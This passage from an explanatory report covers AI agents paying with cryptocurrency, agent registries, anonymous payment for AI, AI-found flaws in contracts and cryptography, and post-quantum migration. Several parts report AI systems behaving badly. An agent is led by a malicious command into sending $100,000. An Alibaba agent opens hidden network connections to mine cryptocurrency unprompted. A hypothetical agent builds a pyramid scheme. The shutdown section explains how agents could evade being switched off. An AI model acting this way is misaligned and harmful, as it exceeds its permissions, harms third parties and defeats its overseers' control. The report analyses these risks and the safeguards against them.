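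In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) list spending limits and human signatures among the safeguards that researchers should develop for such agents. They also warn that an agent might learn to deceive people into approving whatever it sends them. Human approval is also weak because people sign what their screen shows. In a talk in Singapore, transcribed in FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), Buterin recalled the theft of about $1.4 billion from users of the wallet company Safe. The attackers targeted the software between the users and the blockchain, not the contracts. Buterin expects AI agents to replace much of that software, and had recently updated a blockchain record using a script written by an agent on a local computer. He thinks this removes the risk of a hacked website but adds the risks of prompt injection and of the agent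 misunderstanding the transaction.

Companies may want these permission rules more than a new way to pay. Basis Desk's *a16z* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the investor a16z crypto, cites a survey of 150 corporate IT and security managers. Of these, 69% saw security as an obstacle to using agents, and only 27% thought their existing identity systems could govern agents at scale. The investor, which has a stake in the conclusion, suggests using blockchains as shared registers of what each agent may do, when its permission expires and whether its owner has withdrawn it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues more narrowly that wallet rules and audit records are useful but blockchains solve neither prompt injection nor bad management.

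### x402: paying inside a web request

The agent in the example already knew the supplier's price and address. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a website supply both to an agent that has never visited before. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and which sites hardly ever used. A purchase works like this:

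1. The agent requests the image from the supplier's website.
2. The site replies with code 402, the price ($4), the currency and its payment address.
3. The agent signs a message that authorizes a transfer of $4 in USDC to that address. The message includes an expiry time and a unique number, so nobody can use it twice.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed message attached.
5. The site passes the message to a facilitator, a service that submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas.
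6. USDC's contract checks the signature and moves the money, and the site sends the image.

The agent needs no account with the supplier, no credit card and no gas. But these steps don't force the site to send the image after the agent pays. The security analysis *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites add-ons for refunds and escrow, in which a contract holds the money until the goods arrive.

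A daily cap is also hard to enforce on x402 payments. If the payer is a smart account, USDC's contract calls it to confirm the signature, but the call is read-only, so the smart account can't add the $4 to its running total. The smart account can instead top up an ordinary wallet to $50 once a day and let the agent pay from that. The most an attacker could take in a day is still $100, by emptying the wallet just before and just after a top-up. But the ordinary wallet can't enforce the list of suppliers, so the farmer gives up the rule that stopped the attacker completely.

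### How much of the traffic is real

x402's payment counts look impressive. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every payment they could identify on Base, Coinbase's network on top of Ethereum, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. A rougher count on Solana, another blockchain, added 49.5 million payments worth $9 million.

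Because facilitators pay the gas, anyone can produce payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Real agents are automated too, so an automated payment pattern is not a sign of fraud. The researchers therefore traced where the money came from and whether it ever left the group of accounts that sent it.

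| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Payment to someone outside any identified group | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

About 85% of the payments circulated among linked accounts. In November 2025 three accounts paid themselves 27 million times, and all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single account. That account returned 98% of the money to the operator.

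Some internal payments may come from real customers, because a company that manages wallets for its users can look the same on the blockchain as an operator paying itself. Some outside payments may be fakes that the team couldn't trace. Only $187,861 of the total demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The team puts real independent commerce somewhere between that figure and $20.3 million, which is everything it couldn't prove fictitious. The catalogue is evidence for the lower end of that range. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 payment addresses, and just 249 of those had ever earned $10.

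### ERC-8004: registries for agents

An agent that finds an unknown image supplier needs some reason to trust it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries for this purpose, and the first version went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry records scores from customers. The validation registry lets an agent request an independent check of its work, such as rerunning the job or verifying a cryptographic proof or a hardware certificate. The check is meant to be stronger when more is at stake, as with a medical diagnosis compared to a pizza order. The farmer's agent would look up the supplier, read its scores, buy an image and then leave its own score, optionally with proof of payment.

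In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one person opens many accounts to pose as many people.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
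| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the more than 170,000 registered agents had a live service. The scores were hard to compare because each reviewer chooses what to measure. A score of 95 might mean that a service was online 95% of the time or that a customer liked it. The validation registry, which could have provided stronger evidence, had not launched on any of the three blockchains.

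The registry does not let an agent's owner rate it, but the owner can do so from another account. An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard stated that Sybil attacks would remain possible and left it to others to build services that filter the reviewers. Requiring proof of payment with every review would help less than it seems to, since owners can cheaply make x402 payments to themselves. Owners can also sell an agent's identity, so a fraudster could buy that of a supplier with a good history. Until the filtering improves, the farmer's agent would do better to rely on the list of three suppliers that the farmer chose.

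### Escrow

Escrow lets an agent buy from a supplier it has no reason to trust. The agent pays into a contract, which releases the money to the supplier when a condition is met and returns it if a deadline passes first. The hard part is writing a condition that the contract can check. If the supplier has published the hash of an image file, the contract can confirm that the supplier delivered exactly that file, but it can't check whether the image is too cloudy to be useful. A person or an AI would have to judge that, with the problems that human and AI judges have.

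Computation is easier to check. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe a way to check it on Base. The client puts the payment in escrow, and the worker locks up a deposit and returns a result that anyone can challenge. A challenge starts a dispute game like the one described earlier, except that each round divides the run into eight parts instead of two, so 11 rounds are enough for a run of 4 billion steps.

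All this is hardly worth the trouble for a $4 image, because the farmer can lose at most $4 and then drop the supplier. It makes more sense for a job worth thousands of dollars, which would need the farmer's signature anyway.

### zkAPI: paying for AI without giving a name

If the farmer's agent pays an AI company for each question through x402 on a public blockchain, anyone can see how often it asks, and the company can link all the questions to one account. Paying by credit card hides the payments from the public but gives the company the cardholder's name.

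On 1 October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation launched zkAPI with the Open Anonymity Project, an open-source privacy group. *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026) describes how it works. The user deposits money in a contract, which records the balance as a private note. Software on the user's device produces a zero-knowledge proof that some funded note backs the request, without revealing which one. A zkAPI server checks the proof and issues a temporary access key with a spending cap. The user sends questions directly to the AI company with that key. When the key expires, the server deducts the cost from the private balance.

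The system has to stop people from spending the same deposit twice without finding out who they are. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, the February 2026 design that zkAPI implements, have the user number each request, starting from 0. Every request reserves a maximum cost $C_{max}$, and the server later refunds the unused part. If $D$ is the deposit and $R$ the refunds so far, the user can make request number $i$ only if

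$$(i+1)\,C_{max}\le D+R.$$

If a user deposits $100 and each request has a $1 maximum but actually costs 20 cents, the user gets 80 cents back per request. The user can make 496 requests, which leaves 80 cents, too little to cover the $1 maximum for another.

A user who tries to use one number for two requests reveals their own secret key. For each number, the software derives a slope $a$ from the secret key $k$. It also turns the question into a number $x$ and sends the server

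$$y=k+ax.$$

Suppose $k$ is 7 and $a$ is 3. A question with $x=2$ gives $y=13$, which fits many possible keys, so the server learns nothing about $k$. But if the user reuses $a$ for a question with $x=5$, the server also gets $y=22$. Two points determine the line, so the slope is $(22-13)/(5-2)=3$ and the key is $13-2\times3=7$. Real systems use very large numbers in a finite field. The server spots the reuse because both requests carry the same serial number, called a nullifier. Anyone who works out the key can claim the deposit. The proof guarantees that the user calculated all these values correctly.

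The design includes a further deposit, which the server can destroy if the user breaks the AI company's rules, for example by asking for help with building a weapon. The server can't keep the deposit, so it gains nothing from false accusations.

Several people replied to Crapis and Buterin that a user's questions may reveal who they are even if the payment is anonymous. Someone who asks about their own farm by name, for example, has identified themselves. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face added that the length and timing of replies could let a server group requests by user. The engineer also said that an anonymous user can't easily dispute the server's account of what a request cost, and suggested charging one of a few fixed prices instead of giving refunds. Users would pay 20–40% more for capacity they didn't use, but the server would have nothing to misreport. Defenders of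 the design answered that hiding the payer and hiding the question are separate problems, and that trusted hardware can address the second.

Buterin's "paranoid mode" for a personal agent combines several such measures, according to *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents* (Faridi, 2026). zkAPI hides who pays, the Tor network hides where the request comes from, and a model on the user's computer rewrites the question before it is sent.

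### What agents with wallets have lost

Marino and Juels' paper, updated since 2025, describes two losses that show why limits matter. In 2025 an agent called AIxbt sent about $100,000 in ether, Ethereum's currency, to someone who had fed it a malicious command. In 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

A $50 daily cap would have blocked both transfers, including the second, which involved no attacker. But Lobstar Wilde wasn't paying in a stablecoin, and enforcing a dollar limit on a token whose price moves requires a price oracle. An attacker who can lower the price the oracle reports can withdraw more tokens. A limit on the number of tokens avoids the oracle, but its dollar value changes with the market.

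These two cases don't show how often agents lose money. Both agents were public characters whose mistakes made news, and a company whose private agent paid the wrong invoice has little reason to announce it.

### Agents nobody can shut down

Marino and Juels worry more about agents that harm other people than about agents that lose their owners' money. In their example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency by any means, and it creates a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. A bank could freeze the account and reverse the payments, but nobody can remove the contract from a blockchain unless its creator built in a way to do so. The contract could keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped, and the agent's address doesn't reveal who runs it. Contracts can also pay accomplices automatically, so people who don't trust the agent might still work for it.

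They add that safety researchers test whether AI agents can get money, because an agent with money can buy computing power. An agent doesn't always need an owner to give it a wallet. Marino and Juels cite an agent in development at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

A developer can also deliberately make an agent hard to switch off. The agent keeps its wallet key in a trusted execution environment, where the machine's owner cannot reach it. If many independent hosts run such machines, the agent can move to another host when one shuts down and pay for hosting from its own wallet. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run agents on a decentralized network of this kind. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026)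 consider it possible that agents will soon earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent. Whoever runs the agent's servers can still turn them off, and agents could already make payments through ordinary financial companies. This argument is good for most agents today, including the farmer's. It is weaker for an agent spread across many hosts, since each host can turn off only its own machine. But such an agent still needs a language model. The provider of a commercial model can cut the agent off, and running an open model means continuing to pay for expensive GPUs.

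Companies can also control an agent through the money it uses. Marino and Juels concede that the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze accounts and that exchanges which identify their customers can refuse transactions. x402 payments mostly use USDC, so Circle, which issues it, could stop an agent that held no other currency. The agent could avoid this by exchanging its USDC for ether first, but it would then have to find suppliers who accept ether, and an exchange could still refuse the transaction when it needed ordinary money.

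Limits built into the account answer only part of the objection. They protect the farmer from the agent because the farmer sets up the account and wants the limits. Someone who wants an agent to run scams would leave them out, and an agent that escaped its owner could open an ordinary account without limits in seconds. Stopping these agents depends on the hosts, model companies, stablecoin issuers and exchanges, most of which are companies subject to court orders.

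For a decentralized agent whose developer means well, an expiring key would be the most useful limit. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the problem and presses it. An expiring key could require, say, three of five named people to renew the agent's permission to spend every month, so the agent would stop if they did nothing. Users would then have to trust a majority of those five, and some developers chose a decentralized design to avoid that kind of trust. The five could stop the agent, but they couldn't take its money or change its decisions.

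### Who answers for the agent

If the farmer's agent pays the wrong supplier, the farmer bears the loss, much as with a mistake in a spreadsheet. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent harms a stranger and has no obvious owner. Those who might be responsible include the person who launched it, the developers of its software, the company behind the model, the agent's hosts and anyone who shares in its profits, and each can say that someone else made the harmful decision.

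*The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that agents today can't own assets or enter binding agreements, and warns that this would create a "legal and operational vacuum" with millions of agents, too many to supervise by hand. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists legal frameworks for agents on blockchains as an open problem. An ERC-8004 identity doesn't solve this problem, because it leads to an account, not a person. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's design, one commenter argued that society will require identity checks for agents as well as for their users. Another asked how service providers would handle tax forms for anonymous customers.

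Until the law settles this, people who deal with an unknown agent can ask for a deposit instead of identification. An agent that wants to borrow, sell or take on work could lock up money that an agreed arbitrator can award to someone it harms. The deposit would work like the stakes that back re-run computations, except that an arbitrator would have to judge the harm. It would protect only people who thought to demand it, which the victims of a pyramid scheme usually don't.

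## AI as a threat to the code and cryptography of blockchains

The rules in the farmer's account protect the money only if the account's code has no flaws and nobody can forge the farmer's signature. The lending contract also depends on sound code and signatures, because it has to check Ana's evidence correctly and verify who sent it. AI systems are getting better at finding flaws in code, and in 2026 they began to find serious weaknesses in cryptography.

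### Agents that find flaws in contracts

Smart contracts are useful for testing AI agents' hacking skills because their code is usually public and a simulation can show how much money a thief would have taken. In December 2025, Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood before the theft, and must end up with more cryptocurrency than it started with. Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

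The models may have read about many of those thefts during training. Attackers exploited 34 of the contracts after 1 March 2025, too late for most of the models to know about them. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract.

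A thief would have made a profit of $218, while an honest researcher paid a bounty of a tenth of the money at risk would have received $369 and lost more than $3,100 overall. Cheaper and better models help both, but on these figures theft becomes profitable long before honest searching does, unless contract owners pay for the search themselves.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark that uses 120 flaws from 40 security audits. It tests whether agents can find the flaws in a codebase, fix them without breaking the program, and drain the money from a simulated contract. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72.2% of the attack tasks, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Agents did worse at finding and fixing every flaw. They sometimes stopped after finding one, which is enough to steal money but leaves an audit incomplete.

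The models in both tests are several versions old, so current ones probably do better. Developers have an advantage because they can run the strongest available agent on a contract before they put money in it. But older contracts whose code nobody can change stay exposed to every later model.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Buterin argued in September 2026 that AI-assisted formal verification could favour defenders. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always obeys a stated rule. For the farmer's account, the rule might be that the agent's key can never move more than $50 in a calendar day without the farmer's signature. Testers try only some sequences of transactions, so an attacker with a better model may find one they missed. A proof covers every possible sequence, so a better model would not help the attacker break that rule.

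Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, estimates that even experts often take ten times as long to formalize a proof as to write it by hand. Dalal works at Succinct, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains, and used Claude to check in Lean about thirty pages of new arguments behind one of its protocols. This took the team only one to two times as long as writing the paper. The check also exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed that one protocol leaked nothing to an honest verifier when it could leak a negligible amount.

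Claude wrote the proofs with little help, but, as with FlashProve, people had to check the definitions and the statements to be proved. This checking took most of the team's time. Claude kept confusing statements like "every door has a key" with statements like "one key opens every door". It also described cheating provers who knew less than real ones would, and a proof that holds only against these weaker cheaters is worth little. Dalal now recommends that people write the statements and leave only the proofs to the AI.

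A contract can follow a carefully written rule and still be unsafe. Suppose the lenders prove that their contract never lends unless the collateral, at the prices an oracle reports, is worth at least 1.2 times the loan. If an attacker manipulates the oracle into overpricing a worthless token, the contract will lend against that token without breaking the rule. The rule also doesn't require the contract to make any loans.

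Wrong settings and flaws in surrounding software can also make blockchains vulnerable. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* describes thefts from FoomCash and Veil Cash, whose developers had deployed zero-knowledge verifiers with the wrong settings. The verifiers accepted false proofs even though the mathematics was sound, and FoomCash lost $2.26 million. Sanso's *CVE-2025-30147* (2025) describes a flaw in Besu, a program for running Ethereum nodes. One version mishandled a check on an elliptic curve, so Besu nodes could have disagreed with the rest of the network about a block. The developers fixed the flaw in version 25.3.0.

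The theorems that nobody can cheat with signatures or on-chain proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved this assumption. Cryptographers rely on these problems because many people have tried to solve them for decades and failed.

### How signatures use elliptic curves

Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts sign with a curve called secp256k1. Its points are pairs of numbers in a very large finite field that satisfy

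$$y^2=x^3+7.$$

In a toy version with only the numbers 0 to 42, one such point is $G=(2,12)$, because $12^2$ and $2^3+7$ both leave 15 when divided by 43. A fixed rule for adding two points always gives another point on the curve, so a computer can add $G$ to itself repeatedly:

$$2G=(7,7),\quad 3G=(35,21),\quad 4G=(21,18),\quad 5G=(12,12),\quad 7G=(25,18).$$

The multiples repeat after 31 steps. If Alice's private key is 7, her public key is $P=7G=(25,18)$. Computing the public key from the private key is quick even for huge numbers, because the computer can double $G$ repeatedly and add the multiples it needs, as in $7G=4G+2G+G$. Going back, here from $(25,18)$ to 7, is the hard problem, called the discrete logarithm.

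To sign a message, Alice picks a fresh secret number, say 5, and calculates $R=5G$. She hashes $R$, her public key and the message together, which gives a number, say 3. She then calculates $s=5+3\times7=26$ and publishes $R$ and $s$. Anyone can check that

$$26G=R+3P,$$

since the right side is $5G+21G$. The secret 5 hides her private key, and without the key nobody can work out the right $s$ for another message. Bitcoin has accepted signatures of this type, called Schnorr signatures, since 2021. Ethereum accounts and older Bitcoin ones use a different formula that depends on the same hard problem.

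The best published attack on secp256k1 adds multiples of $G$ and $P$ until two different combinations give the same point. On the toy curve, $4G+5P$ and $G+P$ are the same point. If $k$ is the private key, $4+5k$ and $1+k$ must then leave the same remainder when divided by 31, which gives $k=7$. The number of tries grows with the square root of the number of points, so an attacker needs about six tries on the toy curve and about $2^{128}$ on secp256k1, which is the same 128-bit security that FlashProve targets.

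### Why small on-chain proofs need a special curve

Groth16 proofs, which contracts can check cheaply, need a curve with an extra operation called a pairing. A pairing takes one point from each of two groups, with starting points $G$ and $H$, and returns a value in a much larger field, so that

$$e(aG,\,bH)=e(G,\,H)^{ab}.$$

A pairing $e$ lets a contract check a multiplication without seeing the numbers. If a prover sends $3G$, $4H$ and $12G$, the contract can confirm that $e(3G,4H)=e(12G,H)$. With large secret numbers, it would learn nothing else about them. Groth16 reduces an entire computation to one equation between pairings. Ethereum has had a built-in function for checking such equations on the curve BN254 since 2017. EVM Threat Models calls this function arguably the most security-critical of the network's built-in functions.

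The pairing also gives attackers a second route, because they can move the problem from the curve into the larger field, where faster methods exist. Better versions of these methods had already cut BN254's estimated strength from 128 bits to about 102, according to Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an audit report. The privacy-focused cryptocurrency Zcash had moved to the curve BLS12-381 for this reason. Each lost bit halves the work an attack requires, so losing 26 reduced it by a factor of about 67 million, though an attack was still impractical. The curve secp256k1 has no practical pairing, so further advances along this route would not affect it.

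### What happened in December 2026

Earlier in the year, in July, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks, neither of which affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check, even with a Lean proof.

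On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but gave no methods or names. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to adopt post-quantum cryptography.

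On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies write that their researchers separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software fix would not remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought their own switch to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

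*The New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported on 7 December that the weakness involves elliptic curves, according to *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026). The sources said that Anthropic found the weakness in October and that OpenAI largely replicated it in November. Some said the attack doesn't need a quantum computer, and one said it appeared to affect only a weaker version of the standard. The newspaper could not establish which curves were affected or how badly.

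The Ethereum Foundation had already named one in a security warning on 6 December, in which its researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso wrote that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers". *Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) notes that they gave no estimate of the curve's remaining strength and no date by which an attack might be possible. They also did not explain the weakness, so the public cannot tell whether it is the one the AI companies found. Stone lists BN254 as "confirmed broken", which goes further than the Foundation did.

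Drake and Sanso also wrote that Ethereum's base layer is not at risk and that people with money in ordinary wallets do not need to do anything. They advised operators of applications that rely on BN254 proofs to review their security. Their main concern was privacy tools such as Tornado Cash, where people deposit cryptocurrency and later withdraw it to a new account by proving that they made one of the deposits. Someone who could forge that proof could withdraw other people's money. Web3 Is Going Great's *Assume it's cooked* puts Tornado Cash's holdings at about $491 million. Drake wrote separately on social media that people should assume practical attacks are "within reach of well-resourced adversaries".

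Buterin also raised doubts the same day about BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's validators use to sign their votes. According to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, he described it as "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe", but he was relying on unverified rumours.

| Claim | Basis as of 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The US agencies and both companies confirm it |
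| The US post-quantum standards are unaffected | Both companies say so, but outsiders can't check |
| The weaknesses involve elliptic curves | Unnamed sources quoted in the press |
| Only a weaker version of the standard is affected | One of those sources |
| BN254 is insecure against ordinary computers | The Ethereum Foundation says so, without explaining why |
| BLS12-381 may be within a government's reach | Buterin, citing rumours |
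| Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, is affected | Nobody has shown an attack |

If the lending contract accepted Groth16 proofs on the elliptic curve BN254, someone who could break that curve could forge a proof giving any borrower a score of 27. FlashProve's large, hash-based proofs would still be sound, but the contract checks only the small proof made from them. Intel signs its hardware certificates with another elliptic curve, P-256. Google announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting website authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, citing "increased urgency" but no attack. Dispute games rely mostly on hashes, but the parties still sign their moves with secp256k1, which is also an elliptic curve.

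### Cryptography without elliptic curves

Alice can sign a message using only a hash function. To sign a yes or no, she picks two secret numbers in advance and publishes their hashes. She reveals the first number to say yes or the second to say no, and anyone can hash the revealed number and check it against the published hash. Signing a 256-bit hash of a message takes 256 such pairs. Each set of pairs is safe for only one message, so practical schemes use a Merkle tree to put many sets behind one short public key. A forger would have to find an input that produces a given hash. The attacks on elliptic curves exploit how points add, and a good hash function has no such structure. A large quantum computer would cut the search from about $2^{256}$ steps to $2^{128}$, which is still far too many to carry out.

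The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. One uses hash-based signatures. The other two, one for signatures and one for exchanging keys, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The security of these two standards depends on how hard it is to find short steps between grid points. The two companies write that the NIST standards use different mathematics from the algorithms with the new weaknesses, and that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. But HAWK was also a lattice scheme, so AI may find more weaknesses in lattice schemes. Hash-based designs look safer, since the July attack on AES, a related kind of algorithm, worked only on a reduced version.

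Hash-based proof systems still need careful design. Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline* reports that teams building proofs of whole Ethereum blocks had been using different security assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation told them to measure their systems with one shared tool and gave them a target of 100 bits of provable security by May 2026.

### What migration asks of Bitcoin and Ethereum

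Post-quantum signatures take much more space than current ones. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard, needs 3,732 bytes for a signature and public key, compared with about 100 today. Sent as ordinary transaction data on Ethereum, those bytes would use up to 60,000 gas, almost three times the 21,000 that a simple payment uses.

To replace Bitcoin's signature scheme, developers must agree on a new one, and enough users must adopt software that accepts it. Each owner then has to move their coins to a new type of address, using the old signature one last time. Many addresses contain only a hash of the public key, which protects the coins until the owner first spends from the address and reveals the key. Coins whose owners have lost their keys can never move. If attackers learn to break secp256k1, the community will have to let thieves take the exposed coins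 or change the rules to freeze them, even though holders trust it not to change the rules.

Nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. Drake argued the same day that secp256k1 was now open to doubt, but he called his numbers "speculative best guesses" and told people with less than $10 million that they didn't need to do anything for now.

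Ethereum has more parts to replace, but it started earlier. ForkLog's *Ethereum Foundation Establishes Post-Quantum Security Team* reports that the engineer Thomas Coratger leads the new team. A smart account can change its signature check because the check is part of its code, but ordinary accounts need a change to the network's rules. Validator signatures are harder to replace because thousands of BLS12-381 signatures can be combined into one of 96 bytes, and hash-based signatures can't be combined this way. Researchers therefore plan to replace the combined signature with a hash-based proof that all the votes are valid. The Foundation aims to finish by the end of 2027, which Daodu describes as a goal and not a deadline. Buterin now says the work on validators has sped up, but Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, notes that he gave no date.

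Unchangeable code also becomes a liability when a contract has to migrate to new cryptography. Nobody can replace the verifier in Tornado Cash. That used to be a reason to trust it, but it means users can migrate only by withdrawing. The lending contract's developers can stop using BN254 if they hold a key that lets them change the verifier. But if the one-week delay that protects lenders from a bad new model also applies to verifier changes, the old verifier stays in use for a week after someone breaks it.

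### Who gets to know

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or exact timelines. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Buterin wants the companies to publish the findings, or at least to name the algorithms at risk.

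The argument for secrecy is that attackers could use the details at once, while defenders need months or years to migrate. Even naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look. But the secret may not last. If press reports are right, OpenAI largely reproduced Anthropic's result within about a month, and other laboratories may soon have models that can do the same. Until the algorithm is named, its users will keep putting off a change they could make now.

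Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) goes through the companies' statement sentence by sentence, separating what readers can check from what they must take on trust, and finds that it gives almost no detail about the weaknesses. Anyone can recompute every payment on Ethereum, but only a small group at the two companies and in the US government knows which of the curves behind those payments are weak. According to the *Times*, the NSA asked both companies to limit further work to small teams in close contact with the agency, although one official said the agency didn't believe it could legally force them to.

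Secrecy also prevents the findings from giving the public more confidence in new cryptographic algorithms. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green writes that AI could hardly have become good at breaking cryptography at a better time, because the world is already choosing new algorithms. Green hoped that public AI attacks would give people more confidence in the algorithms that survive them.

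The companies could prove they have an attack without revealing how it works. For a curve like BN254, anyone can hash a public phrase into a point $P$, and nobody should be able to find the number $k$ for which $P=kG$. If the companies published $k$, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second. This works only if they can run the full attack. They would also have to name the curve, which is the minimum Buterin is asking for.

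## What checking costs, and when a blockchain is worth using

Suppose the drought contract will pay a farmer $10,000 if a model's output indicates that the crop has failed. The request and reply total 1,024 tokens, the most that one FlashProve proof can cover. The contract could accept the operator's answer unchecked, rely on certified hardware, allow a week for others to re-run the model, or require a zero-knowledge proof.

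The table shows what one answer costs by each route, assuming that a GPU rents for $2.50 an hour and gas costs 0.2 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). The ether price, $1,333.75 on 5 December 2026, comes from a quote alongside EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). The gas figures include about 31,000 gas for sending a transaction and recording the answer.

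| Route | Extra GPU time | Delay | Gas | Money locked up | Who is still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's word | none | seconds | 31,000 (0.8 cents) | none | the operator |
| Hardware certificate | up to 0.02 seconds | seconds | 38,000 (1 cent) | none | the chip maker, whoever holds the machine, the software's authors |
| Re-running | 0.13 seconds per checker | 7 days | 227,000 (6 cents), plus 2 million (53 cents) if there is a dispute | the $10,000 payment and a deposit of $101 to $10,000 | at least one honest checker, and in some designs most of a committee |
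| Compressed proof | 9.3 seconds, plus compression | about 4 minutes, plus compression | 250,000 (6.7 cents) | none | the proof's cryptography and its setup |

Every route also relies on the blockchain's validators and on anyone who can change the contract. The hardware row uses figures that *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites for an H100, which lost 2.9% of its speed when serving 64 requests at once and 15.4% when serving one. The deposit is $101 if checkers catch 99% of cheats and $10,000 if they catch half.

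### Working out the price of a proof

FlashProve takes about 223 seconds to prove 24 requests together, or 9.3 seconds each. At $2.50 an hour, each request costs 0.65 cents, and the cost stays under a cent at rates between $2 and $3 an hour. Proving a request alone takes 58 seconds and costs 4 cents. The 39 minutes of preparation cost $1.63, which adds almost nothing per request when spread over 16 million requests.

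Given FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, running the model without a proof takes about 0.13 seconds and costs roughly 0.009 cents. A provider may balk at spending two-thirds of a cent to prove the answer, but neither cost matters much to someone awaiting $10,000.

Posting the proof on Ethereum costs far more than making it. Since May 2025, Ethereum has charged 40 gas for each nonzero byte in transactions that consist mostly of data. At that rate the proof needs about 751 million gas, which would fill more than 12 blocks at the current limit and cost about $200. At 16 gas per byte, it would need 300 million gas and cost $80.

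A compressed proof avoids this. Checking it and recording the answer takes roughly 250,000 gas:

$$250{,}000\times0.2\times10^{-9}\times\$1{,}333.75\approx\$0.067.$$

The fee varies with demand. At 2 gwei the same check would cost 67 cents, and at 20 gwei it would cost $6.67.

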